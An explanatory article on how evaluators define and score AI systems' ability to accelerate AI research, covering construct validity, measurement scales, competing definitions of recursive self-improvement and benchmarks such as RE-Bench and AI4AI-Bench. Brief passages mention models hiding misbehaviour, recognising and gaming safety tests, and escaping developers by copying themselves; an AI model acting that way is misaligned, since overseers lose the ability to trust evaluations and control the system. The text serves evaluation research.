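# Measuring AI self-improvement: how evaluators define and score AI systems' ability to advance AI research

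## Why evaluators want to measure AI self-improvement, and what measuring requires

AI self-improvement means AI systems carrying out or speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. Evaluators use the term for several different quantities and have no common unit for them. AI companies, nonprofit research groups and government institutes still try to measure it, partly because several companies have promised stronger safeguards once their models reach set levels of ability.

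AI research here covers all the work of developing and improving AI systems, including safety work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides it into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. Second, they design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, they run the experiments, which can be as simple as starting a program, although a large training run spread over many machines needs people to watch for failures and step in. Fourth, they analyse the results, which suggests new ideas. AI can be used at any stage and to any degree, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything.

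Evaluators know more about some of these stages than others. Coding has many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) but choosing ideas has few, and Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI helps with monitoring a training run. They cite one early experiment, from 2025, in which AI systems predicted which of two research proposals would score better on benchmarks and in some cases outperformed human experts.

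### Why faster AI research is a safety concern

Progress in AI depends on researchers' labour, computing power and data. David Rein, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, explained the basic worry in a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. If AI systems can replace researchers' labour, progress could become very rapid, because the research would improve the systems doing it. Many copies could work in parallel, day and night, as long as there is computing power to run them.

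The speed of AI self-improvement matters because safeguards have to be ready in time. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look like a success. Capabilities would then advance faster than the methods for controlling them. Changing laws, retraining people and building public understanding already take years, and are also limited by how fast people can work and learn. Inside a company, automated researchers would produce more code and more decisions for people to check, perhaps with fewer people left who understood the work. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Rein added that a developer's own safety tests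 could stop working during such rapid progress, because a more capable system may recognise a test and game it while staff are too rushed to notice.

There are serious reasons to expect a smaller effect. Rein himself pointed out that labour is only one input to research. If research also needs computing power and data in roughly fixed proportion, even a thousandfold increase in labour might change little. Automation could also make oversight easier. AI agents (models with tools that can take many steps towards a goal) leave logs that people can audit far more closely than they could audit a colleague, and AI could speed up the building of oversight tools. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the net effect would be good or bad. The main argument for measuring is that both the size and the direction of the effect are empirical questions.

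### Who tests AI systems, and for what

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the usual practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. A capability assessment combines several evaluations with expert analysis to decide whether the model could raise the risk of severe harm. Developers typically assess help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous AI research. The kind of assessment that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one the developer has already judged safe. Kinds that take more resources test whether the model lacks a specific skill, or simulate a large part of a threat from start to finish.

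Outside the companies, METR tests how much computer work AI agents can handle, from minor changes to a program up to AI research without human help. Epoch AI, a research group, models trends in AI and their economics. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models and is the main developer of Inspect, an open-source platform that other evaluators use to run their tests.

The first tests in this line were meant to detect AI systems that could escape their developers and keep themselves running. METR's first public report, published in July 2023, described a method for assessing whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles they met in the wild. METR's research list shows its emphasis then shifting toward AI research. By September 2024 METR was running OpenAI's o1-preview through a suite of AI research tasks alongside its autonomy tasks, and in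 November it released RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, with data from 71 attempts by human experts. METR continued to assess replication, including in its 2025 assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but by autumn 2025 Rein named rapid acceleration of AI progress as the threat that concerned METR most. In 2026 METR went beyond test tasks by surveying technical workers and then assessing research acceleration at Anthropic.

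This shift made measurement harder, because an evaluator can check whether an agent has copied itself to another server but has no similar check for whether it can do AI research.

### Constructs, and the example of temperature

Psychologists have long dealt with this kind of problem, because they too use noisy instruments to study things that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends borrowing their methods. The central term, "construct", comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) and means an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes to show up in test performance. Anxiety is an example in people, and the ability to do AI research is an example in AI systems.

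An operational definition makes a construct measurable by defining it through a procedure. For example, a psychologist could define hunger as the hours since an animal last ate. Cronbach and Meehl objected that someone interested in the body's need for food can't accept this definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. Similarly, an evaluator could define AI research ability as the score on a fixed set of tasks. The score would then be correct by definition, but evaluators would learn nothing about research outside those tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recommends a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates the loose background concept, a precise version of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. Evaluators should settle the precise version first, then check the instrument against it.

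*The Benchmark Trap* contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales, which measure things that have a definite metric. Temperature once lacked such a metric, and Cronbach and Meehl describe how it gained one. People first judged temperature by touch. The expansion of a column of mercury turned out to track what they felt, though it doesn't resemble hotness, and different observers agreed on the readings. The readings also made other regularities clearer. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with it. Physicists later developed a theory of molecular motion that explained why mercury expands with heat. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch, even though touch was the original standard.

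Early thermometry faced a circular problem. A thermometer needs fixed points, but confirming that an event always happens at the same temperature seemed to require a thermometer. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, retold the account from the book *Inventing Temperature*. People first proposed the hottest day of summer as a fixed point, then settled on boiling water, then found that water boils gently and violently at different temperatures. One early thermometer has a separate mark for each. The temperature of steam proved steadier than that of the water, but only because ordinary air contains dust on which steam can condense.

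Evaluators are still at an early stage in learning to measure AI self-improvement. Researchers' impressions of how useful a model is provide a rough measure, and there are several candidate tests. No theory yet explains why a model that does well on one research task should do well on the next.

### What kind of number a score is

Even a good instrument can produce numbers that don't support the arithmetic people do with them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the changes one can make to all the numbers without losing information.

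| Scale | What the numbers establish | Changes that preserve it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | Length, periods of time |

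The line between ordinal and interval scales matters most for self-improvement, because people want to know whether progress is speeding up. Suppose the best model scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years. That looks steady. But if the scale is only ordinal, the squares of those scores are just as legitimate: 100, 400 and 900, with yearly gains of 300 and then 500, so progress is accelerating. Square roots give about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and now progress is slowing down. All three versions rank the models identically. On an interval scale the ambiguity goes away, because the ratio of one gain to another survives every permitted change:

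$$\frac{(ax_3+b)-(ax_2+b)}{(ax_2+b)-(ax_1+b)}=\frac{x_3-x_2}{x_2-x_1}$$

Hours form a ratio scale for duration, but not necessarily for research ability. A model that moves from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may or may not have gained as much ability as one that moves from ten-hour tasks to twenty-hour tasks, depending on how task duration relates to ability.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use Stevens's scheme to design statistical software ignore both the classical objections to it and decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores is improper, though often fruitful. But this dispute is largely about which statistics an analyst may compute. A claim of acceleration is still unsound if it reverses when someone relabels the axis.

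### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. An AI system's results can change with the run, the grader and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and budget that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On ten shared benchmarks the rank correlation averaged 0.74, where 1 means identical order. On four others, which required models to write an answer that exactly matched a label, it averaged 0.25. The lower agreement was probably due to a difference in prompting, since HELM had shown the models worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these figures are rough.

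A reliable score must also be valid, meaning that the evidence supports reading it as a measure of the intended construct. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. For example, a coding benchmark may support the claim that a model can fix bugs but not the claim that it can do AI research. Messick identified two threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can reflect something extraneous, as when a science exam is hard to read or a pupil has seen the passage before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an AI example of the second problem, in which help from a model can raise people's scores through fluent or wordy text without improving the skill under study.

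Evaluators can check an interpretation in several ways. One is content validity, which concerns how well a test covers the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns of tests that cover only the part that is easy to measure. This concern applies to tests of AI research ability. Rein said METR focuses on software tasks because they bear on the risks METR worries about, AI developers concentrate on them, and they are easier to grade. Filan replied that if self-improvement takes five skills, an AI that has four of them is in a very different position from one that has all five. For example, if each skill accounts for a fifth of the working time and AI makes four of them instantaneous, research goes only five times faster, because people still do the rest at the old speed. Rein called the concern legitimate and hoped that a diverse enough set of tasks would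 correlate with whatever it left out.

A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outcome that people care about, measured either at the time of the test or later (predictive validity). For AI research, the natural outcome is how much AI actually speeds up the research. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion, such as a psychiatrist's rating of a patient, may be no better than the test. Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them have the same weakness. Rein became less sure what test scores imply for real work after a METR trial in which programmers badly misjudged the effect of their AI tools.

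Finally, scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The high correlation supports interpreting the test as a measure of anxiety, and the low ones rule out the possibility that it measures ambition instead.

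Michael Kane's approach to validation, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* explains for medical educators, organizes such checks. The evaluator lists the inferences that lead from a score to a decision, then gathers evidence for the most doubtful ones. For self-improvement, the inferences might go from a score on some tasks to ability on tasks of that kind, then to ability at AI research in general, then to faster progress, and finally to a decision about safeguards. Testing more models on the same tasks strengthens only the first inference.

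### How well existing benchmarks do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest review of current practice. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, along with its tasks, scoring and claims.

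Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a third (32.4%) included a comparison with human performance. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most cases a reader couldn't tell a real difference from noise. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from this:

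- define the phenomenon
- measure nothing else along with it
- sample tasks representatively
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for test items leaking into training data
- compare models statistically
- analyse the errors
- argue explicitly for validity

The review's own coding has a reliability problem, because most articles had one main reviewer and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two people coded (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). I would trust the large gaps, such as the rarity of statistical tests, more than the exact figures. The review also left out most benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything after 2024, which together include most tests of agents on AI research.

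Bean and colleagues studied what benchmark designers wrote, while Desai and colleagues analyzed the scores of 53 models on 48 benchmarks, after dropping eight others that no longer separated the models or had formatting trouble. Benchmarks of "reasoning" and of "knowledge" ranked models in much the same way. Desai and colleagues also compared how well two statistical models predicted answers held back from the fitting. One gave each AI system a single ability across a pair of benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate abilities improved the prediction score by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

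Desai and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their numbers don't transfer directly to agents that work for hours. They also note that one general ability may drive scores across many benchmarks, and their analysis doesn't remove this effect. A test of AI research could therefore correlate strongly with other research benchmarks even if it measured only general ability, so the correlation alone wouldn't show that the test measures research ability.

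## Five different quantities called self-improvement

Writers use the term "AI self-improvement" in conflicting ways. The oldest argument on the subject comes from Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

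This argument moves from a premise about ability, meaning what a machine can design, to a conclusion about growth, meaning how fast machines improve over time. That step assumes that each gain in ability outweighs the rising difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's "unquestionably" because ideas may become harder to find, or research may run short of something that more intelligence can't supply.

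### Competing definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky defined a recursive process as one with a new feedback loop, running from the final output back to the design of whatever does the improving. One of his examples is a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the payments. The friend now earns $100,500 a year, but earnings never rise further. To get compound growth, the friend has to reinvest the payments, and keep doing so. If $y$ is the total earned so far, and $c$ and $r$ are constants, the two cases are

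$$\frac{dy}{dt}=c \;\Rightarrow\; y=ct \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=ry \;\Rightarrow\; y=y_0e^{rt}$$

An AI system that speeds up one research project, once, is like the single bond.

Robin Hanson, an economist, replied that feedback loops are common. Better transport, for example, lets people trade over longer distances. This supports a more specialised economy, including more specialised transport, which then improves faster. Hanson also pointed out that people take the easiest gains first, so returns tend to diminish. Both points suggest that we learn little from finding a loop until we know how strong it is. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) put the question in roughly those terms, using the first nuclear reactor as an illustration. The reactor's behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. When $k$ is below 1, a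 chain reaction dies out. The reactor ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

Current definitions of recursive self-improvement differ mostly in how strict they are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Clark also described a "prosaic" version that month, in which AI companies' productivity begins to compound. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an economics paper, uses the term more loosely, including cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had begun there. In a research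 note for METR, two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper explain that they avoided using the phrase as a technical term for this reason.

Cunningham and colleagues instead define three conditions separately:

- *R&D automatability*: AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration*: AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model).
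- *Intelligence explosion*: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Automatability is a weaker condition than automation. A company could have agents as good and as cheap as its researchers and still employ the researchers, because regulation requires it or new tools spread slowly. The definition also includes cost, so an agent that matches a researcher at ten times the price doesn't meet it.

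An intelligence explosion, in turn, requires more than self-sustaining acceleration, because capability must become infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a capability $A$ that grows at the rate $A\log A$. Its proportional growth rate is $\log A$, which rises with $A$, so progress accelerates forever, but $A$ is still finite at every date. Probably nobody in the field expects a literal infinity, and models that produce one are meant to fit only for a while.

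### The quantities and their units

These definitions draw on at least five things that an evaluator could try to measure.

| Quantity | Unit | Possible instrument | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent can do alone | Score against a human baseline, or the length or cost of tasks completed | Research tasks with a fixed scoring rule | Whether anyone uses the agent, and usually the choice of problem |
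| Uplift: how much AI speeds up human researchers | A factor, such as 2× | Randomised trials and staff surveys | Delays that don't depend on people's work |
| Share of research that AI does | Percentage of code, working time or spending | Company records | How much the work matters |
| Rate of capability progress | Index points per year, or a doubling time | The same tests on successive models | What caused the progress |
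| Feedback strength | Percentage change in research progress per 1% change in capability | Economic models fitted to several generations of AI systems | How long each cycle takes |

The Anthropic essay reports figures for every quantity in this table except feedback strength. To measure what an agent can do alone, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The increase is large and the test stayed the same, but the company warns against reading 52× as a speedup of real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

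Anthropic's agents have also studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem where it is less clear how to find the answer. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

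On uplift, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The estimate covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, so it excluded work they took on only because AI made it easy. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

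Even a perfectly measured uplift would differ from the speedup of research as a whole. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, making people four times faster cuts the total time to $0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625$ of the original, a speedup of only 1.6.

One of these quantities is the share of work done by AI. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026 to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The percentage therefore depends on which code is counted, and code is only one part of research. Chan and colleagues propose tracking other records too, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour. A thought experiment by Ajeya Cotra, which Cunningham quotes, gets closer to how much the work matters. In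 it, evaluators consider whether progress would slow more if a company lost all its AI systems or all its people. Cotra uses "parity" for the point at which losing the AI systems would slow progress more. No company is likely to run that experiment, so evaluators would have to rely on estimates.

Evidence on the rate of progress comes from repeating tests on successive models. Anthropic cites METR's finding that the length of tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Such figures don't show what causes the progress, and here too the apparent rate depends on the scale used. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a real example from chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

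Feedback strength is the hardest to observe, because it links one generation of systems to the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks it into parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the effect were lost. The fraction of that effect that survives testing, review and integration into the next system is $\chi$, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Suppose a small gain could raise productivity by 3%, half of the effect survives, and the next gain is 2% harder to find. Then $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 0.75. If the company improves its review process so that 80% survives, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ rises to 1.2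 with the same models.

The formula omits the length of the cycle. If a company's $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is slightly above 1 and it takes a year to build each successor, it might see nothing unusual for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities instead and reach a closely related threshold. They roughly estimate that feedback was strengthening in 2026 but was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

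### How the quantities come apart

Progress can slow even when AI research is fully automated. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed stock of computers. Each generation of systems works 20% faster than the last, but each improvement of the same size takes 50% more work than the one before. If one improvement took six months, the next takes $6\times1.5/1.2=7.5$ months, and the one after that more than nine. If each generation instead worked 50% faster and each improvement took 20% more work, the next improvement would take 4.8 months and the one after that 3.8. Research is fully automated in both cases, so the degree of automation doesn't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The slowing case is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing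 steadily.

Progress can also double even if no AI agent can work alone. Suppose a model writes experimental code, notices training runs that are about to fail and drafts the analysis, but loses track of the task if nobody corrects it for ten minutes. Researchers who use it might complete twice as many useful experiments a month with the same computers. Uplift and the change in the rate of progress would both be large, but the model would score near zero on a test of unassisted research projects. Burtsev similarly argues that feedback can be strong with many people still involved, provided they evaluate and integrate AI contributions efficiently. Conversely, a highly autonomous system whose results keep failing evaluation contributes little to its successor.

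The opposite mismatch occurs when agents can do the work but aren't allowed to. A company might keep agents away from its main codebase for security reasons, or require a person to approve each experiment. Its agents would score high on tests, but AI's share of its research would be close to zero. If the company lifted the restriction, that share could jump within weeks without a new model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. That seems right, but the starting share could have been tiny, and the growth reflects decisions about adoption as well as better models.

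Fast progress doesn't require feedback. Developers can also achieve it by buying more computing power, and they have increased the compute used for training four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Burtsev therefore treats rapid improvement as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI gains are amplifying themselves.

Feedback might also improve some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. An AI system could keep getting better at making training code efficient, and so speed up its further improvement at that task, while improving only slowly at work that is harder to check. Two evaluators with different benchmarks would then report different rates of progress for the same system, and both could be correct.

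### What a single score would have to assume

The five quantities could be rescaled and averaged into one score, but only by choosing weights that no measurement supplies. Suppose one company has an uplift of 3× with AI writing 20% of its code, and another has an uplift of 1.5× with AI writing 80%. Which company is further along depends entirely on the weights. An average could also count the same improvement several times, because some of the quantities partly cause others. Uplift speeds up progress, and progress produces more able agents.

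A better approach would be to combine these quantities in a causal model and use the acceleration of AI progress it predicts as the single score. This gives the numbers a common meaning, but the model has to assume how much research effort a given gain in capability adds. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on the size of that effect, because uplift studies don't report capability gains in a form that fits the calculation. They also expect the effect to change as models improve, and think the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

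The score would also have to assume that companies adopt new abilities at a predictable pace and that the slowest part of research stays the same. The slowest part has already changed at Anthropic, where human review became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. A model fitted to the earlier period would therefore overstate the benefit of even faster coding.

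## Scoring AI agents on machine-learning research tasks

What an agent can do alone is the easiest to test directly of the quantities that writers call self-improvement. An evaluator gives the agent a research task, limits its time or computing power, and scores the result. The score is hard to interpret without points of comparison. For example, to judge a training script that runs in 47 seconds, we need to know how long it took before the agent changed it and how fast a competent person could have made it.

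### One task from design to score

METR's RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues released in November 2024, has seven environments. Each consists of a computer with code, data and GPUs (the chips used to train AI models), along with instructions and a scoring program. In one environment, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new examples) without changing what the script does.

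The scoring uses two fixed points. The starting solution, here the slow script, scores 0. A reference solution, which an expert wrote in advance, scores 1. If $m$ is the measured result, then

$$\text{score}=\frac{m-m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{ref}}-m_{\text{start}}}$$

For this task $m$ is the logarithm of the running time, so halving the time earns the same credit whether the script took ten minutes or one. Google DeepMind published a set of real numbers in its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The script took 300 seconds at the start and 94 seconds in the reference solution, and the model got it down to 47. The formula then gives

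$$\frac{\ln 47-\ln 300}{\ln 94-\ln 300}=\frac{-1.85}{-1.16}\approx 1.60$$

The score can exceed 1 because the reference solution is good but not the best possible. If the score used seconds instead of their logarithms, the same result would score $(300-47)/(300-94)\approx1.23$. Both versions rank agents identically on this task, but could rank them differently once an evaluator averages over all seven tasks.

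To see how human experts score, METR had 61 of them make 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts, and in 24% they scored at least 1, matching or beating the reference solution.

The result of the 2024 comparison between experts and AI agents depended heavily on the time allowed. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best attempt, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one agent wrote a faster GPU program than any expert did, but people made better use of extra time. Some of the agents' early lead probably came from the time experts needed to read unfamiliar code before improving it.

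### Other tasks and other ways of grading

RE-Bench was expensive to build because METR had to recruit the experts. MLE-bench (Jun Shern Chan, Chowdhury, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) avoids that cost by reusing 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The competitions' leaderboards provide the human baseline. OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, requires an agent to rebuild the experiments of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests long software projects rather than research. The agent has to recreate an existing program that it can run, without seeing its source code.

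| Test | What the agent hands in | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Predictions for a Kaggle competition | The medal they would have won on the human leaderboard |
| PaperBench | Code that reproduces a paper's experiments | A language model checks code and results against a detailed rubric |
| Kernel-speed tasks | A kernel, meaning a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip | Tests for correct output, then running time compared with a baseline |
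| MirrorCode | A new version of an existing program | Hidden tests compare its output with the original's |

Scores based on running times or matching outputs are hard to dispute, but they only suit work with an exact criterion. A rubric can cover more of what researchers do and give partial credit for an unfinished project. However, the score then depends on the grading model, and a half-finished replication may have earned its points on the easier parts. PaperBench also gives the agent its research question and method, so a perfect score would show that the agent can carry out someone else's idea. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the approach to other scientific disciplines.

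The scoring formula can hide progress too. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an agent one GPU and a script that trains a small language model, and the agent has to reach a target quality in as little training time as possible. The score is the fraction of the baseline time saved:

$$\text{score}=\frac{t_{\text{baseline}}-t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

with negative values set to 0. Training twice as fast scores 0.5, four times as fast 0.75, and eight times as fast 0.875. Each doubling of speed earns half as much as the last. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it takes about 28% of the baseline time and is 3.6 times as fast. An agent that doubled this human record would score about 86%. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that progress was running out.

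OpenAI caps scores at 1 on PostTrainBench Lite, another test in the same suite. The agent gets five hours and one GPU to train a base model to do well on a chosen benchmark. The base model has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Its score before the agent's training counts as 0, and the score of the developer's instruction-tuned version counts as 1. If the base model gets 20% of the benchmark right and the instruction-tuned version gets 70%, an agent whose model reaches 50% scores $(50-20)/(70-20)=0.6$. Agents whose models reach 70% and 90% both score 1 because of the cap.

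### Benchmarks aimed at self-improvement

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, argue that the usual benchmarks miss the ability that matters most for self-improvement, which is improving the training algorithm (the procedure by which a model learns from data). Hardware eventually limits the gains from faster kernels, while a better training algorithm makes every later training run more efficient, including the one that produces the next agent. But an agent can often score well without changing the algorithm. It can prepare the data carefully and combine several predictors on Kaggle problems, or choose good training data on PostTrainBench. The paper also cites a study of autoresearch, a setup in which the agent may rewrite anything in one training file. The agent's edits amounted to adjusting numerical settings, which older automatic search methods did better.

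AI4AI-Bench contains ten research repositories with the code for published training methods. Each covers a different family of methods, such as preference optimization, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer, or pruning, which removes parts of a finished model. The agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the method and can check its ideas as often as it likes against a rough measure that takes little compute. It then submits only its source code, so a model it has already trained doesn't count. The evaluators run this code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test that the agent could not run. They run and score the repository's original code in the same way.

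The ten tasks have ten different metrics, so Chi and colleagues map each onto a common scale. A model that carries no information about the task scores 0, the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value the metric allows scores 1. In the pruning task, for example, the metric is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better and equals 1 when it predicts perfectly. The original algorithm gives a perplexity of 53.4. An agent that lowered it to 16.2 would score

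$$0.1+0.9\times\frac{\ln 53.4-\ln 16.2}{\ln 53.4-\ln 1}=0.1+0.9\times\frac{1.19}{3.98}\approx0.37$$

On a logarithmic scale, it would have covered 30% of the distance to a perfect predictor, compared with 71% using raw perplexity. Chi and colleagues prefer the logarithm because it puts perplexity on the same scale as the suite's other prediction tasks.

The researchers tested six systems in 29 configurations, each of which attempted every task once. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the final algorithm was worse than the repository's original. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 changed only things like settings or model size. The other 122 changed how the model learns, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest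 setting, the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

These scores are low partly because Chi and colleagues set the top of the scale at a perplexity of 1, which neither models nor people can reach because ordinary text is never fully predictable. There is also no human baseline, and an expert might not do much better in four hours. The number of failed attempts is more informative, since those agents could have scored about 0.1 by returning the code unchanged. The gap between 0.226 and 0.126 is harder to interpret, because stronger systems and higher effort may lead both to more ambitious changes and to better work in general. If so, ambition explains only part of the gap.

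*AutoDataBench* (2026) tests agents on a different part of the work, writing new training tasks that target a particular model's measured weaknesses. A useful task has to be hard for the model but still solvable. Agents covered the weaknesses well, but only one in five of their tasks had the right difficulty. When they kept the feature that had made the target model fail, every other solver tended to fail too, and the easiest way to avoid this was to restate the original problem. Giving the agents four times as long tripled the score. The benchmark doesn't test whether training on the tasks would fix the weaknesses, so a high score would not by itself show that the tasks improve the model.

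### What AI companies report

OpenAI's September 2026 suite for GPT-6 Astra had five tests. Three covered the small training run, PostTrainBench Lite and kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. A fourth, MLE-Bench Revised, contained 72 competition problems. The fifth, probably the closest to real research, consisted of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay results, and because finding them requires searching through a lot of information but not building anything new. It therefore expects progress on debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability.

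Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. This was better than its predecessor's score but below the level OpenAI treats as indicating "High" self-improvement capability. The result is imprecise because there are so few bugs. If they were a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval would be about 63% to 88%.

An older OpenAI test, OPQA, also drew on the company's internal research problems. OpenAI dropped it after a review found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. A low score could therefore have come from faulty questions rather than a weak model, a serious defect when the company uses low scores as reassurance. Two months later, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra did meet the High threshold, the first of its externally released models to do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in his review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

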